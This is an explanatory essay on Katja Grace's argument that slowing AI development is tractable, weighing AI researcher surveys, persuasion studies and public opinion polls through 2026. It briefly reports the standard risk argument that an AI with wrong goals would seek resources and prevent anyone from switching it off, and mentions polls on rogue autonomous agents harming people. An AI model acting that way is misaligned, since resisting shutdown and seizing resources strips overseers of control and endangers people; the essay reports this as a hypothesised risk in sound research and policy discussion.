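# "Convincing people doesn't seem that hard": Katja Grace's argument that slowing AI is tractable

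## What Grace argued and what she was answering

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) is a long essay on whether people who fear advanced artificial intelligence should try to delay it. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI and surveys AI researchers. She posted the essay on 22 December 2022 on the group's blog and on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users had been arguing about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. AI Impacts (2022) summarized it as a reply to "18 or so reasons to reflexively dismiss slowing down AI". One of those reasons was that nobody could persuade enough people of the danger, and Grace answered it in about a page under the heading "Convincing people doesn't seem that hard".

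The danger she has in mind comes from AI systems more capable than people. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with an enormous number of random connections and let an automatic procedure repeatedly adjust them to improve performance on some task. The resulting system may perform very well even though its developers have little idea what goals it has. As Grace puts it, the usual argument is that superhuman artificial agents will have unacceptable values and pursue them aggressively, which will sooner or later lead to the annihilation of humanity. People who make this argument expect a system with the wrong goals to become harmful because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. This is called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent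 and severe loss of human control over the future. Grace estimated that about half of the AI researchers in her latest survey were more pessimistic than she was.

Grace counted three things as slowing AI. Progress in general could slow, for instance because funding fell. People and money could move from riskier work to safer work, as might happen if worry spread about very large models. Or researchers could halt some kinds of work until they were highly confident it was safe, which might mean permanently for an intrinsically unsafe system. She granted that people already discussed versions of this under other names, but she thought open discussion of slowing AI now was missing.

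Grace defines slowing AI broadly. An early commenter complained that many of the things she included were already happening, and that the term should mean only a lower rate of improvement in what AI can do. The broad definition helps her case, since it is easier to show that some form of slowing is achievable than that a halt is.

### The case against trying

Grace began from objections that Scott Alexander had raised in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", an August 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The post opens by jokingly comparing AI safety to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. People worried about AI had founded or helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading AI labs of the time, and some of the largest safety teams worked inside them.

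So a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the companies that respond to shame, and others who cared less would take the lead. Alexander used made-up dates to ask whether readers would rather have superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. The labs were also paying for safety research and giving safety researchers access to their newest models, and a hostile campaign could wreck that arrangement and the goodwill of AI researchers in general. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in a reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, later made the related point that if advocates win public support, the resulting limits on computing power may bind the companies with safety teams and miss the ones that deny they are building anything dangerous.

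None of this depends on people being hard to persuade. Alexander sketched a coalition for regulation that would include organised labour, anti-tech conservatives and civil libertarians. He thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard", but he conceded to the policy people he had talked to that it might be no harder than making AI safe.

Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought that trying to regulate AI would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Someone could share this pessimism about what people want and still expect every voter to accept that AI is risky. Grace replied that societies hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons all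 the time, including nuclear power, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. She thought that pushing for caution was a way of cooperating with AI researchers, since they presumably don't want to destroy the world either and many already take the risk seriously.

"Convincing people doesn't seem that hard" responds to an objection Grace had heard, that coordination through persuasion is "absurdly ambitious" and practically impossible with AI professors, let alone with any real fraction of humanity. As she describes this view, the argument for AI risk is so sophisticated that only the most elite intellectuals can appreciate it, so if professors on Twitter won't be persuaded, the public and foreign governments surely won't be either.

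Grace names nobody who held this view, and it was probably more a general attitude than a worked-out position. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether anyone held it. One had been telling people since about 2017 that the public easily grasps the danger, and felt that the site's users had received the idea badly. Another replied that the whole field of AI governance is based on the assumption that outsiders can recognise the risk.

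### Seven observations

Grace answered the mood with seven observations, most of them from her own experience. The first, and the only one with a number, was that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey she had recently run seemed to put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. If that is right, the typical professor needed less convincing than the professors on Twitter.

She next said that people often accept the argument intellectually without changing what they do. She thought it wasn't hard to help such people organise and act on their tentative beliefs. Borrowing from Alexander, she also noted that many people from AI safety had gone into building AI, some as heads of labs, and presumably already consider it risky.

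The lab founders are some of the best evidence that people can come to believe AI is dangerous. But they are also evidence that this belief doesn't slow AI down, because Alexander tells the same history to explain how worried people came to start the leading companies. People who agree but do nothing pose the same problem for Grace's argument.

Grace's fourth observation is that she could not remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A makeup artist at Sephora ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI. A driver in Santiago agreed excitedly and showed her the copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book about the human future, that lay open on his front seat. She had also talked to a lot of Uber drivers before the pandemic. When she explained the matter to her therapist, who suspected her of catastrophizing, she felt that it "went okay, though we may need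 to discuss again". These people's fears sounded to her closer to AI agents killing everyone than to biased algorithms.

A driver has some reason to agree with a passenger, though a rant is more than politeness requires. A reader with the username Jeroen_W described a different experience in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, saying that friends and family "think I'm crazy" whenever the subject comes up.

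Fifth, Grace suspected that most people had never heard the arguments. She guessed that many assume somebody programmed modern AI systems in the ordinary way, and that they might start to worry if they learned that the systems are about as mysterious to their makers as to everyone else. She hadn't tested this prediction.

Sixth, the early writers on the subject had convinced a fair number of people, including Grace. She names Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s. To her knowledge, they did so without a compelling, accessible account that takes less than two hours to read, so a short, easy text might convince more people. But people willing to read about AI for hours are unusual, and their response may be a poor guide to other people's.

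In the last of the seven, Grace says she "arrogantly" believes she could explain the danger in a way most people would understand and find convincing. Several readers asked her to do so.

Grace's "weak guess" was that the sceptics who can't be persuaded are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI risk community, especially on Twitter. If so, persuasion looked hopeless to people in AI safety because they were judging everyone by the people they argued with most. She also guessed that people with less intellectual status at stake would more readily agree that superintelligent robots are probably bad.

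Grace added that perhaps most people didn't need convincing that there was a problem, though they didn't seem to think it the most pressing one. She called herself "pretty non-confident" about all this. She had only skimmed the polls, and gathered that American concern was substantial but not overwhelming. She also said things might be different in cultures more distant from her own, such as China's.

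She also doubted that anyone had to convince the whole public. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs that the risk is "a massive deal, worth prioritizing" would bring a decent slowdown, though she acknowledged having little evidence for this. This guess and her claim about public opinion could each be wrong independently of the other. A slowdown would also take more than belief in the risk, since by her own account several of those leaders already believed in it.

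Grace argued for less than her essay's title suggests. She could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea, and tentatively guessed yes. Her strongest view was that people in her field applied a double standard. They would readily take on the extremely hard problem of designing a safe superhuman machine, yet dismiss coordinating large numbers of people as unrealistic. She wanted them to think about coordination as ambitiously as they thought about designing the machine.

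### From belief to restraint

Even if people accept the risk, their agreement still has to lead to fewer dangerous systems. Most people imagine a global treaty doing this. They picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country or company does better by building such systems no matter what the others do, so they all build and all end up worse off. On this view, only a binding agreement gets them out, and everyone who signs it has a reason to cheat.

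Grace's counterexample is that the whole world coordinates on eating barely any sand, without a treaty, because eating sand is bad for the person who eats it and nearly everybody knows this. If advanced AI is dangerous enough to be bad for whoever builds it, then people could abstain from building it largely through "a coordination mechanism as simple as distribution of good information". She admits that irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem. But the argument applies fairly well to foreign governments, since no rational government wants to lose its power to machines it can't control.

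Grace also described mechanisms that could work with less agreement. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them prettier than modern ones, because it isn't customary. Norms about acceptable speech can hold when only a small core of people believes in the reasons for them, as long as everyone else fears being scolded. Concern about AI might likewise deter people who don't share it, or lead to similar laws in many places without a central organiser.

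The sand comparison works when the builder expects to lose. A researcher who sees a 5 to 10% chance of extinction also sees at least a 90% chance of survival, and may think the bet worth taking, at least for one more step. One LessWrong commenter pressed this objection, arguing that an AI slightly better than today's best is usually a good thing to have, that nobody knows where the fatal threshold lies, and that if 99 labs stop, the hundredth can carry on. Grace knew that the odds matter, since in the simple game models elsewhere in her essay, the best move changes from building to abstaining as the chance of disaster rises. But the level of worry she found among researchers is probably well below the level at which the sand comparison holds.

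### The argument in numbered form

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Many AI researchers already accept that advanced AI carries an existential risk.
2. The public is already worried, or is easy to persuade.
3. Agreement of this kind leads to restraint, meaning that people, companies or governments choose not to build something they could build.

So advocacy for slowing AI is tractable, which is to say that effort spent on it has a fair chance of moving things.

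Grace states the first two premises, the second with all the hedges above. The third premise and the conclusion are reconstructions. She writes that agreement *could* produce restraint, through good information, stigma or local laws, and adds her guesses about organising people who already agree and about the ten lab leaders. She closes more mildly than the numbered conclusion, saying she had not seen "much reason here to be very pessimistic about slowing down AI". She was rebutting the claim that slowing AI is hopeless, and for that it is enough if persuasion sometimes works and sometimes changes what people build, but campaigners need the stronger, numbered version.

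The argument is most vulnerable at its third premise. People can be receptive, meaning ready to accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic when they hear the claim, without wanting AI slowed, and Byrnes expected the effort to fail at that point. Those who do want it slowed may still not act on that wish, and may vote on the price of petrol instead.

### The essay's influence

Grace's LessWrong post drew 551 points and 182 comments. The site's users later voted on the best posts of 2022, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists hers fourth among the 161 with a positive score, out of 5,330 posted that year. Two of the three posts above it were Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and "Death With Dignity", both of which Grace cites for the view that even a huge effort would gain only a year or two. Lizka, who curated the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, singled out the part on convincing people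 as evidence on "a real crux". By September 2023, the essay was on the reading list of an AI safety course run by the training organisation BlueDot.

The users who reviewed the essay for the LessWrong vote thought it had mattered. One credited it with helping to change the prevailing view. Another called it quite influential, in a two-sentence review written only so that the essay could go to the vote. A third guessed that it had been very influential but said this was hard to tell. That reviewer recalled that many people, including the reviewer, had taken up slowing AI as a goal around the time the essay came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, so the essay is unlikely to account for all of that change.

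The same reviewer had mixed feelings about the result. The arguments that had since become popular were mostly about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, and the reviewer thought they would count equally well against many technologies the world is better off having.

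## Whether AI researchers already accept the risk

Grace took her 5 to 10% figure from the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which she has led four times since 2016. That summer her team wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered. For the next round, in October 2023, the team wrote to people who had published at six conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50, and 2,778 took part, 15% of those the team could reach.

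### What Grace's team asked

Most respondents saw only some of the questions, so the 2022 medians of 5% and 10% come from 149 and 162 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording. The basic question was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." A second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the basic question. Each respondent got one version at random.

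| Version of the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Extinction through loss of control of AI (the second row) can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways that could happen. Yet in both years the people who got the narrower question gave the higher median. This looks like a framing effect, where the wording of a question changes people's answers, and it is a reason to treat "5 to 10%" as a rough figure.

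In a broader question, everyone in the survey was also asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

In 2023, 68.3% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more. On the broad question, that share had fallen from 48% to 38% since 2022, so researchers had not become more pessimistic after ChatGPT and a year of public alarm.

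Of the same respondents, 55% said that concern about future risks from AI comes "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can put the risk at 5% and still think that people who warn about it misunderstand the research.

Other surveys have found less concern. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues review several in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 forecasting study, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. That study had an earlier deadline and left out disempowerment, which would explain some of the difference. A 2022 survey of computational linguists is harder to reconcile with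 Grace's argument, because only 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum thread, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that they "should be out soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper that puts the basic ESPAI question to 241 AI models, still used the 2023 round for its human comparison.

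### Whether the 5% is real

The most obvious worry about the survey is non-response bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but the response rate was 15%, so that group makes up less than 9% of everyone invited. Any claim about researchers in general assumes that the 85% who didn't respond think much like those who did.

Self-selection can change the answer a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a public event at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40 to 60% range to a slightly altered version of the basic question. They weren't AI researchers, and they answered more than two years later, so self-selection is only part of the explanation.

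Grace answered her critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Her team also looked up 589 people who hadn't responded and compared them with 369 who had. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median (10%), so a more representative sample might have been more worried.

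Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". Their median was also 5%. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to promote a cause, so it is hard to see how committed worriers could have produced the headline number.

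Some researchers may also have skipped the survey because of their views on AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will surpass people at everything. The five-outcome question requires that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians are just as high. However, respondents reached those three last, after many questions about machines overtaking people, which may have made the idea seem more natural.

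Another possibility is that people write 5% when they mean something tiny. In one study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny number, and that she knows of only one study with such a large effect. She seems right that many respondents would have to make this mistake to move a median of 5%.

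AI researchers also have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable. That is a serious problem for anyone using them to judge how dangerous AI is, but it matters much less for her premise, which is about what researchers believe.

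Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has objected that most respondents have not thought hard about the matter, and this objection fits the premise better. In September 2026, Christiano himself saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Grace's best reply on non-response strengthens Christiano's objection, since it relies on people who had barely considered the question. Respondents who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, but perhaps they had done so because they were already worried. The 5% is therefore not worth much as a judgement of the danger. It is more useful as a measure of receptivity, because it shows that the typical researcher with no settled view doesn't dismiss the possibility when someone raises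 it.

### The University College London survey

A team at University College London (UCL) seems to have found the opposite in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. About 3% of the answers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

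Karanam, a member of the UCL team, wrote a popular account titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers that question with "Our survey suggests not". That doesn't follow, since researchers whose greatest worry is something else can still worry about extinction. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and is nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with fake news would tell Grace "5%" and the UCL team "misinformation" without contradicting herself.

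ESPAI respondents had similar priorities. When Grace's team listed eleven worrying scenarios in 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%), which all overlap with what Grace asked about. Since one answer could fall under up to three categories, the combined share could be from 4% to a little over 10%. That is still a small minority, though no single worry in the survey exceeded 11%.

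O'Donovan and colleagues think Grace's approach is the flawed one because it treats researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among researchers. This seems too harsh, because Grace's papers report a very wide spread of answers, with 64% of respondents in 2023 giving some chance to both the best and the worst outcomes. But a question that names extinction makes respondents think of it, while an open question leaves them to bring it up themselves. The UCL result is therefore better evidence of salience, or how much the risk of extinction mattered to researchers compared with other issues, and in 2024 it didn't matter much to most of them.

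The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 surveys people started out of 99,516 invitations. Grace puts it at 4%, which is close to the 4.3% given by the 4,260 surveys O'Donovan's team analysed. The 15% response rate for Grace's own survey counts everyone who entered any answer, so it is more comparable to the 7.6%.

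| Share of people invited | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |

Grace's 15% response rate also excludes 1,607 emails that bounced, and including them would lower it to about 14%. By any of these counts, her rate is at least roughly twice UCL's, which is unsurprising because UCL didn't pay its respondents. UCL also surveyed a broader group of people with papers in a public archive, including those who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. This may explain some of the difference in tone between the surveys.

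### Persuading researchers directly

Neither survey tried to change anyone's mind. The researcher Vael Gates came closer in 2022 by interviewing 97 AI scientists and presenting the main arguments for AI risk to them one at a time. When Gates followed up some months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but far fewer said it had led them to do anything new at work. The interviews had no comparison group, and people who agree to a long conversation about the future of AI may be more open-minded than their colleagues. Even so, the pattern resembles Grace's observation that people often accept the argument and carry on as before.

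Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, then tested which introductory readings work best. They showed 28 machine-learning researchers a selection and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative they found it. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, such as a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt. They liked the more philosophical material least, including Joe Carlsmith's long argument that AI systems might seek power.

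The exact ranking means little with 28 readers, but the general preference is plausible, and it complicates Grace's hope for a short, easy text that would convince most people. A text that convinces a driver in Santiago may not convince a machine-learning professor. The preference also suggests that some researchers who seem closed to the conclusion have only seen it presented in a form they dislike.

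### From accepting the risk to wanting AI slowed

The 5% median supports a modest version of Grace's first premise. Someone who raises the danger with a typical AI researcher can expect a hearing, though probably not someone who already worries about it much. Whether that researcher wants AI slowed is a separate question, and Grace's team asked it in 2023. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

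| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Only 34.7% of respondents wanted slower AI progress, while 38.4% wanted faster, even though most people in the survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Support for a slowdown was this low although the question told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual fear that a less careful rival would pull ahead.

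Safety research was much more popular. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. This gives Grace's argument some support, since she counts moving effort from riskier to safer work as a form of slowing AI. But respondents could want more safety research without wanting less of anything else. Just over half called the problem of AI doing "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" very important or among the most important in the field, yet they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

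In the UCL survey, about 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). People content with the current pace could also disagree with that statement, so the result isn't necessarily more favourable to slowing than that of Grace's survey, in which 62% wanted progress at the current speed or slower.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable were more likely than those who don't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This complicates the idea that belief in the danger leads to caution, although the worried 5% may not be the same people who want speed. Persuading researchers that very powerful AI is coming could plausibly make some of them enthusiastic and others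 worried.

Both surveys also represent university researchers better than researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems. More than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and researchers in industry were only 61% as likely as average to answer Grace's. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from both settings, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that surveys mostly of academics could understate concern inside the labs.

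Opinion may have shifted since 2024. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI if its risks outpaced human oversight. Because the signatories were self-selected, they may not represent the field, and they asked for a way to slow AI later, not for an immediate slowdown.

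In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is well above the 34.7% in 2023, but the two questions differ. A researcher could want the few largest projects held back and still welcome faster progress everywhere else, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how many people changed their minds.

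## Whether the public is worried and can be persuaded

Grace's evidence about people outside AI research came mostly from conversations. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had had similar conversations with Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events, and he wrote on LessWrong that ordinary people find the danger easy to understand. But Jeroen_W's friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Another LessWrong commenter had gauged opinion among Uber drivers, on Twitter and in some Reddit forums, and concluded that a good part of the world was afraid, but admitted that this was "a terrible sample".

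These conversations are hard to compare. Grace and Critch had years of practice at explaining the subject, while Jeroen_W wondered whether bad explanations were to blame. It is also easy to mistake worry about something else for agreement. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone who talked to him about extinction might still have found him receptive.

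Polls at least reach people who didn't seek out a conversation about AI. But a poll can measure worry about AI in general, belief that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, or support for slowing AI down, and a high number for one is only weak evidence of a high number for the others.

### Polls up to 2023

The British survey Grace cites asked a representative sample about eight visions of a future with AI. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed.

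Americans were more evenly divided. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 adults by the polling firm YouGov. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, paid for it. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, 31% supported developing them and 27% opposed it. About a third expected such machines to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

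By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was widely known and thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. The Sentience Institute, a research group interested in the moral status of AI, found in that year's AIMS survey that 49% of Americans said AI development was too fast and 2.5% said it was too slow. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up.

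The AIMS survey also shows how much question wording matters. 71% of people said they supported government regulation that slows AI, but 37% said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. Those shares add up to 108%, so some people must have been agreeing with whichever version they got. The same respondents also supported many kinds of bans. 63% would ban AI smarter than humans, but even more, 72%, would ban robot-human hybrids. Some of the support for banning superhuman AI may therefore reflect a dislike of anything that sounds like science fiction.

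Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults from an online panel in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. When told that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others didn't, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, compared with 58 to 61% support in YouGov's versions of the question.

Early polls disagree so much about whether the public expects AI to do more good or more harm that no single figure deserves much trust. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had found only 9% expecting more good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile robots. But the two pollsters also got quite different answers (70% and 55% in favour) to nearly identical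 questions about a federal agency for AI, so their samples probably differed too.

### General worry in 2025 and 2026

Americans have since become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, had reached 52% by August 2023, and stayed within a couple of points of that afterwards.

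Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a university panel survey that interviewed mostly the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. In the second round, 39% of 1,320 adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. People most often expected harm to privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). In the earlier round, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research. The survey had no question about extinction, so it measures ordinary worry, which is already common without Grace's arguments.

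Young people are more negative about AI than old people. In Annenberg's polling, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, against 30% of those over 65. Gallup found that attitudes worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic than people who don't use it at all (29% and 54% negative in Annenberg's summer round), though people who already dislike AI may avoid it. But in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users were worried in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans.

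Grace suspected that attitudes might differ in more distant cultures, and they do. In a 25-country survey that Pew ran in spring 2025, which didn't include China, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about half, and was 16% in South Korea. Someone who easily persuades people in San Francisco may find a much less anxious audience in Seoul. Support for some caution is more widespread. Zhang and Dafoe report that 82% of their American respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management, and compare this with 88% in a 2017 European Union survey.

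### Belief in existential risk

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, comes closest to Grace's subject. Of the American adults polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The 73% total is far above the 46% who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but Quinnipiac's poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, and "potentially threaten" is softer than "end".

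People who say they are concerned about extinction could mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that it makes them anxious, as Rethink Priorities noted about the YouGov question. Respondents sounded much calmer when asked only how likely extinction was within a set period. In April 2023, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. When YouGov asked about likelihood without a deadline, 44% said extinction was very or somewhat likely.

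Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many others believed in the ten-year risk, in case some were embarrassed to admit that they believed in it themselves. The median guess was 13%, close to the 9% who said they believed in it, so not many people were hiding the belief, at least in 2023.

Even in September 2026, when Quinnipiac asked Americans which was more concerning, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Together, these polls support the claim that most Americans are open to the idea of a dangerous, independent AI, but not Grace's impression that people's fears are mostly of that kind.

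### Support for slowing AI

Polls with quite different sponsors found that most respondents think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports the results of a February 2026 survey. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

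| Pace of AI development | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Majorities in both parties hold this view, though it is more common among Democrats than Republicans (76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll).

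Thinking that AI development is too fast is a mild opinion, and answers vary more when polls ask about stronger positions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. People who accept a pause when it is the only proposal seem to prefer a milder option when one is available. This is fairly encouraging for Grace, since both answers count as slowing AI under her definition, but less so for a campaign that wants a complete halt.

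Support is highest for measures that sound like common sense. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, also found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would reject an off switch that has no downside for them. The Quinnipiac question is more informative because it mentions a downside, slower development, though most respondents don't expect that to hurt them personally.

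Members of the public are much more likely than AI researchers to want AI slowed. About a third of the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey wanted slower progress, whereas 77% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. Grace was arguing against roughly the opposite view, that professors are easier to persuade and the public can't be persuaded.

But many people want AI slowed for reasons other than losing control of it. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two survey rounds, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Grace doesn't think mixed motives matter much. She argues that public dislike can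 hold back genetic engineering without anyone understanding it, and that clumsy opposition to AI would probably slow it too. That may be right about speed in general, but it is less convincing for her other kinds of slowing, such as moving effort from riskier to safer work, because they require somebody to know which work is risky.

### How much it weighs with people

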